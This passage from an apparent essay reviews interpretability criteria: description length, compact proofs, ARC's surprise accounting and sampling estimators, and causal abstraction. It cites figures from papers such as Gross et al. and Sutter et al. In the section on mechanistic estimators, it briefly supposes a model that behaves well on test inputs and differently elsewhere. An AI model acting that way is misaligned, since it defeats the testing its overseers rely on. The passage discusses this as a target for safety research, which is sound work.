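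Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those that rebuilt the images equally well. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits can share. Autoencoders with more active features learned small fragments, and those with fewer learned something close to whole digits. This is encouraging evidence that a short description can also have readable parts, though strokes in small images are an easy case.

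Counting bits also helps to decide when a feature should split. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder could represent them with two features, or with three, for A alone, B alone and both together. Using three always reduces the average number of active features, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. If A and B are independent, the description grows from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input. If they occur together on 9% of inputs, it shrinks to 0.60 bits.

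A short code can be hard for people to read, as compressed files are. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature without checking which others are active.

### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders describe activations, which are the results of a computation, and don't show how the weights produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply MDL to the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network into components that are each a full set of weights. Training minimises three losses:

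- The faithfulness loss measures how far the sum of the components is from the original weights.
- The minimality loss measures how much the output changes when only the k most influential components run on a given input.
- The simplicity loss grows when an active component covers more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than it needs.

They tested this on toy models whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One model squeezes five inputs through two dimensions, and each input uses its own column of a weight matrix. The components matched the directions of these columns almost perfectly but were about 11% too small. Another model computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron helps compute several functions. The method found a component for each function, and mostly succeeded when the neurons were spread over two layers. A circuit made of whole neurons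 couldn't separate these functions, because they share neurons.

The method needed a lot of computing resources, since every component was as large as the network, and researchers had to guess k in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. A small network predicts how important each piece is on each input. During training, the new method scales down the unimportant pieces by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. It recovered the mechanisms in the same toy models with almost no shrinkage and also worked on models where the older method failed.

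The two methods gave different results for the model with 50 neurons. The older one split the model's output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function, while the newer one found a single mechanism that covers the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older result was wrong because k was badly chosen, but they also say they hadn't been sure what the right answer was. So even in a toy model, two ways of minimising description length can divide the same network into different mechanisms.

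*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It mainly adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to ablate the pieces marked as unimportant. Without a test like this, a method could invent a separate piece for every training input, mark only that piece as important, and reproduce every output perfectly, even though the resulting lookup table would have no connection to how the network works.

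The method has five loss terms. Two measure how well the output survives random and adversarial ablations, and a third keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. The fourth penalises using many pieces on one input. The fifth penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, because they take more bits to store. An error in a piece's stored numbers does damage on every input where the piece is important, so a piece that is important more often must be stored more precisely. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often the piece is important.

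The decomposition ended up with 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average token needed 205. Naming those 205 takes about 1,400 bits, and the pieces active on one token contain fewer than a million numbers. All the pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million. The saving is therefore only per token, since the full list of pieces isn't clearly shorter than the weights.

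Giving the method eight times as much room for pieces barely changed how many it used, which is good evidence that it avoids the lookup-table problem. The pieces reproduced the model less well. Keeping only those marked as important raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The adversary could still find damaging combinations, and the divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320. Some failures of this kind are acceptable, since an adversary can add up tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but it is unclear how many.

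The larger difficulty is that the method shortens a description of the weights in use, but researchers want a short description of what the network computes with them. The paper calls the first "merely a proxy measure" for the second. Its diagrams show which pieces influence which others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them alone.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) presents a rival method that limits connections instead. It splits each weight matrix into the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so every piece connects to only a few channels. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to replace a matrix equally well. Its circuits also needed fewer active connections, in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The original version of the adversarial method didn't reproduce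 the model well enough to enter this circuit comparison, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version. Their result is useful for scaling, but the comparison counted active connections, which their method is designed to keep few.

### Dependence on the language

These methods give different answers partly because they count different things toward the description's length, and the same problem appears in the animal classifier. If each box or wire adds 80 bits instead of 16, the single box takes 2,288 bits and the refined diagram takes 2,320, so the undivided network becomes the better explanation even though the network has not changed.

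A famous theorem seems to offer a way out. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints x, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for language B written in language A. Putting this interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program that prints the same string, so the shortest A program for a string is longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example. The lengths of their shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string, however long.

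The constant c hardly matters for long enough data, but it can matter a great deal for circuits because, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes, it can be arbitrarily large. Because the constant affects both sides of a comparison, the theorem guarantees that two languages rank a pair of explanations the same way only if the explanations differ in length by more than 2c.

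Someone can make a description short by designing the language it is written in. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build, for any chosen string, a language in which a very short program produces that string. It also describes how to build a language in which a string of zeros counts as more complex than any other string of its length. Someone could likewise design a language in which a single symbol stands for GPT-2 Small, and the whole network would then be a very short explanation of itself.

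Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree much more closely. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes his guess that description lengths would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for *War and Peace*, his example, but not for the 68-edge circuit, which takes only about 700 bits to name.

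The usual reply is to fix one code before comparing explanations. Practical MDL needs a restricted code anyway, because no program can find the shortest description of every possible dataset. Fixing the code also prevents cheating, because no code can make every explanation short. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. But someone still has to choose the code, and Grünwald warns that merely "intuitively reasonable" choices can make the result arbitrary. A fixed code therefore works well for comparing two explanations, but it gives much less support to a claim that one of them is the true mechanism.

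Gauderis and colleagues would choose a code that favours parts people tend to find readable, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. They treat this as a bet, and if it is wrong for some network, the search should fail to find a shorter description. Researchers will then learn that the network isn't simple in the way they hoped. This is a reasonable use of a preference for readable parts, as long as nobody then cites the short description as independent evidence that the parts are readable.

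Another reply is to take account of the reader's limits. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so a short program counts as simple even if it takes centuries to run. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention a variant by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. For human readers this penalty is very small, because even 10²⁰ steps add only 66 bits. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a newer measure called epiplexity, which is meant for observers with limited computing power, but they leave its use in interpretability to future work. The work that a short description leaves to the reader can also be measured by the length of a proof, or by the surprise that remains after an explanation.

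## The view that a mechanism explains when it shortens a proof or removes surprise

On the third view, a mechanism explains a behaviour to the extent that knowing the mechanism reduces the checking needed to tell how often the network gives the right answer. Someone with a complete copy of the network may still have to run it on every possible input to find out. The copy saves none of this checking, no matter how short the code used to write it down.

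One way to measure the saving is to prove that the network is accurate and see how much shorter the mechanism makes the proof. The other, which doesn't require a proof, is to measure in bits how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who knows the mechanism.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the first approach on a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Its input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and it should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

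The models solve the task in a simple way, with a head that gives more weight to larger numbers and copies them to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last in the sequence. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on roughly 0.01% of inputs.

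Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a model's average accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof combines a general argument, which holds for any model of the same design, with a computation on one model's weights that produces b. The computation is by far the longer part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. A good proof is short, and its b is close to the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none.

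They wrote 102 proof strategies, ranging from brute force to very short proofs. The table shows four of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 models. "Cubic" means the work grows with the cube of the number of possible input numbers, which is 64 here.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
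| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof uses only a little of the mechanism. The model's output is a sum of two paths, one through the attention head and one directly from the last number. Because of the way attention averages the numbers, a model that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on the original one. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 60, 10, 25, 31, for example, the proof checks inputs such as 60, 10, 10, 31 and 60, 25, 25, 31, with the first three numbers in the least favourable order. This cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million. The bound drops to 95.3% because the proof must count the original input as a mistake whenever one of these checks fails, even if the model gets the original input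 right.

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it checks them two at a time and assumes the worst case for the third. The mechanism makes this safe because a number well below the largest gets very little attention, so all such numbers can be treated as whichever one would do the most harm. The averaging trick splits a quantity that hardly varies into its average and a small remainder, then assumes the worst case only for the remainder. Without this trick, the bound falls by half.

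Gross and colleagues compare these assumptions to ablation, except that a proof has to allow for the most damaging values the unexplained parts could take.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times the number used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. This is strong evidence that people who only partly understand a mechanism can still use it to prove guarantees that they couldn't get by testing.

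### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, a measure of how much understanding the proof leaves out. This is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour in full, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. To calculate it, Gross and colleagues separate the steps the proof accounts for from black boxes, whose values they can only work out case by case. A black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers has 128 unexplained dimensions. They add up the dimensions of all the black boxes to get the proof's total.

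The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box that returns 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, which makes about a billion dimensions, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof has five smaller black boxes, which are tables of how each number or position affects the attention and the output. Together they have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴.

The network has only 8,320 weights, so brute force leaves about 130,000 times as many unexplained dimensions as there are weights. Having every weight doesn't reduce that number, because the measure counts how much remains to check.

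Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and some of it is unsurprising, since checking fewer values usually takes fewer operations.

A better test held the length of the proof fixed. Some of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with its largest component, which captures only that larger numbers get more attention. On average this component is about 620 times larger than the next one, but the ratio varies between models. The bounds were tighter for models with a higher ratio, and in the clearest case the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. So the same proof strategy proved more about a model when the simple explanation described that model more accurately.

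Across all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. More understanding allows a shorter proof, but a shorter proof usually loses detail. A loose bound can also reveal a gap in the researchers' knowledge. For example, Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to bound the copying step with little computation, and they attribute this partly to not knowing how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. They also say they gained no qualitatively new insights into the models from the proofs.

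### Errors without structure

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Its largest component approximates it very well, but finding that component takes some computation. Approximating each of the four matrices in the same way and multiplying the results would take less. Each approximation leaves a small error, however, and a proof must allow for the worst way the four errors could combine. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy that can be proven becomes trivial.

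Suppose a value in one layer is the sum of 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the size of the sum is typically about 10, but it could be 100. If the next layer adds up 100 such values, the typical size is about 100 and the worst case is 10,000. The ratio of the worst case, which a proof must allow for, to the typical case grows tenfold with every layer.

A proof could close this gap by giving a reason why the errors don't line up. That reason may be short if the errors have a pattern. Otherwise, the only way to show that they mostly cancel may be to multiply everything out, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is often the case in neural networks. This is a serious problem for judging explanations by proof length, because a researcher could understand the mechanism perfectly and still have no short proof. The proof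 must also cover everything in the network that isn't part of the mechanism.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation starts with an estimate that treats the parts of a system as unrelated, and the estimate changes whenever someone points out some structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. Unlike a correct proof, this answer could be overturned by a later discovery.

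People who study circuits already reason like this. If one neuron detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels its signal, although they haven't ruled out that possibility. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest number. It follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

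To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that work out for no apparent reason, or equivalently, its free choices. The second measures how improbable the behaviour is to someone who has the explanation. Their sum resembles the length of a two-part code. The terms also correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both terms are in bits, so an increase in one can be compared directly with a decrease in the other.

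ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Each half is a tree of seven gates that reads all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves' outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| Pattern noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
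| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for every input, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. A brute-force proof also has 256 cases.

An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits of surprise. Noticing that the gate is an OR adds 1 bit of surprise, because it could have been an AND, and removes almost 150 bits. This is a large improvement, but it is far from proving that the output is always TRUE.

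The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Matching values in the two halves therefore tend to be opposites. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs. If we treat the choice between AND and OR as random, the correlation halves with each layer of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. Noticing the pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it is barely worthwhile by itself.

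In the last pattern, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. By De Morgan's laws, swapping ANDs with ORs and negating the inputs turns any such circuit into its opposite. One half is therefore always TRUE when the other is FALSE, so the final OR always gives TRUE. Adding this pattern to the explanation takes 7 more bits but removes the remaining 91, which makes the explanation a proof.

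Because of the order of these steps, an automated search that kept only patterns with a clear gain would have stopped at 107 bits. The search that removed one node at a time got stuck in a similar way in the earlier toy network.

### When to stop looking

A total of 23 bits is better than 107, but an even lower total might be possible. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. The designer of this circuit chose one half at random, built the other as its exact opposite and joined them with an OR, which fixed 23 yes-or-no choices. The explanation accounts for all 23, so there is no reason to expect a better one unless the random half happens to contain a pattern.

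ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. Listing them takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. Getting all of them right also took about 1,000 bits of optimisation, so there is no shorter explanation. But if the answers follow from a rule that the network computes, an explanation based on the rule could need far fewer bits, and the table would no longer be good enough.

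Surprise accounting therefore sets no fixed limit on the size of an explanation. The optimisation that went into a model can't exceed the number of bits in its weights, but that is about 3.7 billion for GPT-2 Small, so an explanation could be complete by this standard and still be far too long for anyone to read.

Surprise accounting uses a formula similar to the one for choosing the shortest model of the data, but its purpose is to explain why a given circuit has a property. The data in the example are 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, and the shortest model of them is "always TRUE". That model is accurate, but it leaves out the gates, so it doesn't make this particular circuit's behavior any less surprising. The one-line rule about names had the same weakness.

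The bit counts depend on what one expects of a typical circuit. They assume that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If three-quarters of the gates in such circuits were ORs, noticing that the final gate is an OR would take 0.415 bits instead of 1. Choosing these expectations is much like choosing the language in description length, and surprise accounting has no general rule for choosing them.

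### Explanations that compete with sampling

ARC has since stopped focusing on counting bits. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says it was always confusing to work out why a particular requirement on bits of surprise was necessary. ARC now judges an explanation by the estimates it makes possible. It intends to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic when the chance is too small for random testing to detect.

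ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs.

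The general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every network design there is an estimator, an algorithm that takes a network's weights, an explanation of them and a tolerance ε, and returns an estimate of the network's average output. For any weights, there should be an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights for which the estimator meets these conditions:

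- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- On average, (estimate − true average)² is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error one would expect from averaging over those random inputs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

Without a further restriction, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to give the average over the remainder for a context chosen at random, and there are too many contexts for the explanation to list every answer. Using a second copy of the weights as the explanation wouldn't help either, because the estimator already has them.

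ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example helps. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs but keep 0 for all other inputs, because nothing found in the network's structure shows that it treats them the same way. To reach an estimate of 1, the estimator would need an explanation of why it does. Requiring this explanation is meant to protect against a model that behaves well on test inputs and differently elsewhere.

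The principle is much less demanding of explanations than most interpretability research is. An explanation can be as long as the network and as hard to read, since only an algorithm has to use it. ARC's *AlgZoo* acknowledges that "interpretability" may no longer be the right name for this approach.

### Results so far

The clearest successes are for networks with random weights. The main method, cumulant propagation, tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next. According to a 2026 update from ARC, averaged over random choices of the weights, it estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC has also developed methods for a broader family of problems involving products of random functions, and has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

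These are good results for the estimator, but they don't test the claim about explanations, because random weights contain no learned structure and the explanation can be left empty. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

Trained transformers have been harder. Hilton describes experiments on small transformers, with up to four layers, that tried to estimate the chance of output tokens that appear less than once in 100,000 inputs. The best method that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling, but worse than methods that steer the samples towards the rare output and then correct for the steering. It used only the final layer, so it was a limited test of what a full mechanism could offer.

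AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

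For the smallest model, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the output is a simple linear function of the two numbers. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits. Comparing two coefficients in four of the regions took 4 more. In the other two regions the coefficients were equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which took another 22. These 40 bits account for almost all of the model's accuracy, including its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. They also plausibly match the amount of optimisation in its training, which is ARC's condition for full understanding.

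The same approach would fail for deeper models. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise of checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

ARC analyzed the 432-parameter model as most circuit researchers would, and found that one neuron holds the largest number so far and others hold the largest with one of the inputs left out. Using this idea, ARC built a model by hand that is right 99% of the time. In many papers that would count as an explanation. But the trained model has 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 are densely connected. ARC couldn't turn its partial account into an estimate of the trained model's accuracy as good as one from sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough. Matching sampling is a much higher standard than faithfulness, and current methods are far from meeting it even for a model with 432 parameters.

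### Doubts about larger networks

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, separates the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was. Gradient descent finds the behaviour during training, so a similar search might find the explanation. Christiano gives the second bet less than a 50% chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In the comments, Christiano adds that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone.

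In theory, a model's finished weights may not be enough to explain it. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it does. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each new piece of structure as it forms. It doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem with this kind of structure, and its researcher writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

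It is also unclear which facts need an explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the network could derive this from anything simpler. But if an explanation can take such regularities for granted, it might also take for granted that the model behaves well whenever asked, which is what a safety researcher wants explained. ARC would allow sampling to learn about the outside world, on the grounds that nothing has optimised the world to fool us, but would require a mechanistic account of the model itself. ARC has spent little time on how to separate the two in practice.

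## The view that a mechanism explains when it maps onto a simpler algorithm

On another view, a mechanism explains a behaviour when it carries out an algorithm that people can follow, with variables they can name. ARC named such variables when it described part of its 432-parameter model by saying what certain neurons hold, such as the largest number so far. The algorithm must be small, but the part of the network that runs it can be any size, just as a one-page program may run on billions of transistors.

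A network doesn't necessarily run an algorithm just because it gives the same answers, so the theory of causal abstraction also compares what happens when someone changes part of each. If changing a variable in the algorithm changes its answer, the matching change inside the network should change the network's answer in the same way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that this correspondence is what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

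### Matching interventions

Researchers first write both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables. An intervention replaces some of these rules, usually with fixed values, before the model runs.

Call the network L and the algorithm H. An exact transformation is a pair of functions, τ and ω. The first, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The second, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, they must satisfy

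τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If someone intervenes in the network, runs it and translates the result into the algorithm's terms, they must get the same result as if they had translated the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, the groups don't overlap, and each variable's value depends only on its own group. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show the difference with two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. Suppose a network stores them as y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, so an exact transformation still exists. But working out x₁ now takes both y₁ and y₂, and y₂ already belongs to x₂, so the groups overlap. Setting x₁ to 0 also now requires copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁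 to a fixed value.

### A 13-variable network that runs a 7-variable circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with XNOR, an operation that gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three further variables:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

C is therefore 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. The network's 13 variables are four inputs, eight hidden neurons in two layers of four, and one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0. In the table, p is |x₁ − x₂| and q is |x₃ − x₄|.

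| Network variables | What they compute | Algorithm variable |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | A₁ to A₄ |
| First hidden layer, neurons 1 and 2 | max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) | B₁, which is 1 if they are equal |
| First hidden layer, neurons 3 and 4 | max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃) | B₂, which is 1 if they are equal |
| Second hidden layer | max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q | None |
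| Output | max(0, \|p − q\| − 0.99(p + q)) | C, which is 1 if the output is 0 |

The network is right whenever the inputs are all 0 or 1. If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is the output. If both pairs differ, p and q are 1, the sum is −1.98, and the output is again 0. If only one pair differs, the output is 0.01.

The network also responds correctly to interventions. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, so C is 1. Suppose we give B₁ the value it would have on 1, 1, 1, 0, where the first pair matches. In the algorithm, B₁ becomes 1, B₂ stays at 0, and C changes to 0. In the network, we make the same change by setting the first two hidden neurons to their values on 1, 1, 1, 0. Both values are 0, so p becomes 0 while q stays at 1, and the output rises to 0.01, which translates to C = 0, as in the algorithm. Giving a variable the value it would have had on a different input is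 called an interchange intervention.

Four of the 13 variables don't correspond to anything in the algorithm. Adding a thousand more like them to the network would not make the explanation longer.

If the inputs can be any numbers, the match is no longer perfect, because the network gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other. A more complicated algorithm with this exception built in would match the network better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, since simple algorithms may predict behaviour better. We also need the simpler algorithm in order to call the wrong answer a mistake.

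### Finding the variables in a trained network

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v. Copying either neuron's value from a different input changes both u and v. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis follows u and the other follows v, so we can change each variable separately. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a reversible recoding like this one. They leave open which recodings to allow.

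Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable recoding, or alignment map, automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many numbers in that layer should hold each variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations. The network's own weights never change.
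3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Rotate both sets of activations, copy the numbers assigned to the variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and record its answer.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give that answer, then repeat with other inputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm, measured on pairs of inputs kept out of training. A high score is evidence that the network runs the algorithm. But the search adjusts the rotation until the network behaves as the algorithm predicts, so some of the score could come from the rotation.

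An early success was on the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The XNOR circuit solves this problem. Some researchers had doubted that neural networks could learn to do it in a general way, but Geiger and colleagues describe one that did. Its neurons didn't line up with the circuit's variables, but a rotation was enough to reveal them.

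### Any network can match any algorithm

Rotations are a narrow class of recodings, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
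- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with one neuron per variable in the right order and a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

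The proof builds the map layer by layer. There are far more real numbers than inputs, even if the list of inputs is infinite, so one can recode a layer's activations such that each number in the new code is enough to identify all the original activations. One can then use any of these numbers to look up the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have.

Copying one of these numbers from a different input leaves the layer with two different serial numbers. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it stands for. They work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, find unused activations that make the rest of the network give that answer, and assign the combination to them. There are always enough unused activations, so the map stays reversible and every swap gives the right answer. But only the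 person building the map follows the algorithm, and the network just turns the activations they chose into an output.

Philosophers have known a version of this problem for decades. Suppose a system implements a program whenever someone can pair its physical states with the program's states in the right order. A rock would then implement every program, because it passes through a long series of slightly different states that could be paired with the steps of any program. Geiger and colleagues credit the best-known arguments of this kind to Putnam and Searle. Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that separate parts of the system must correspond to separate parts of the computation, with the same causes and effects. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, but the theorem shows that the problem returns if any map is allowed.

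The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn one. They compared rotations with more flexible maps made of small reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations matched a trained network to the XNOR algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With the flexible maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The difference between layers, which might seem to show where the network stores its variables, therefore depended on the type of map.

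They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to" is ABBA, so the answer is the first name.)

| Network | Algorithm | Can the network do the task? | Accuracy with flexible maps |
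|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, hierarchical equality | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| Random weights, hierarchical equality | The same | No | Over 80% |
| Trained, hierarchical equality | Copy the first object, then work out the answer | Yes | About 50% |
| Random weights, Pythia models of every size | ABAB or ABBA | No | 100% |

The networks with random weights can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption. Their results therefore count even more strongly against the method. An untrained model's activations still identify the sentence, and a flexible map can learn the rest of the task by itself.

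The algorithm that copies the first object is the exception, since its 50% is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues found that the information was present in the activations and think their maps were too small to use it. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the maps are very hard to find, but they were very hard to find only for this algorithm.

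### Complexity hidden in the map

If it takes an eight-layer neural network to connect a language model to an algorithm with one internal variable, the explanation as a whole isn't small, even though the algorithm is. The explanation may also describe the connecting network better than it describes the language model.

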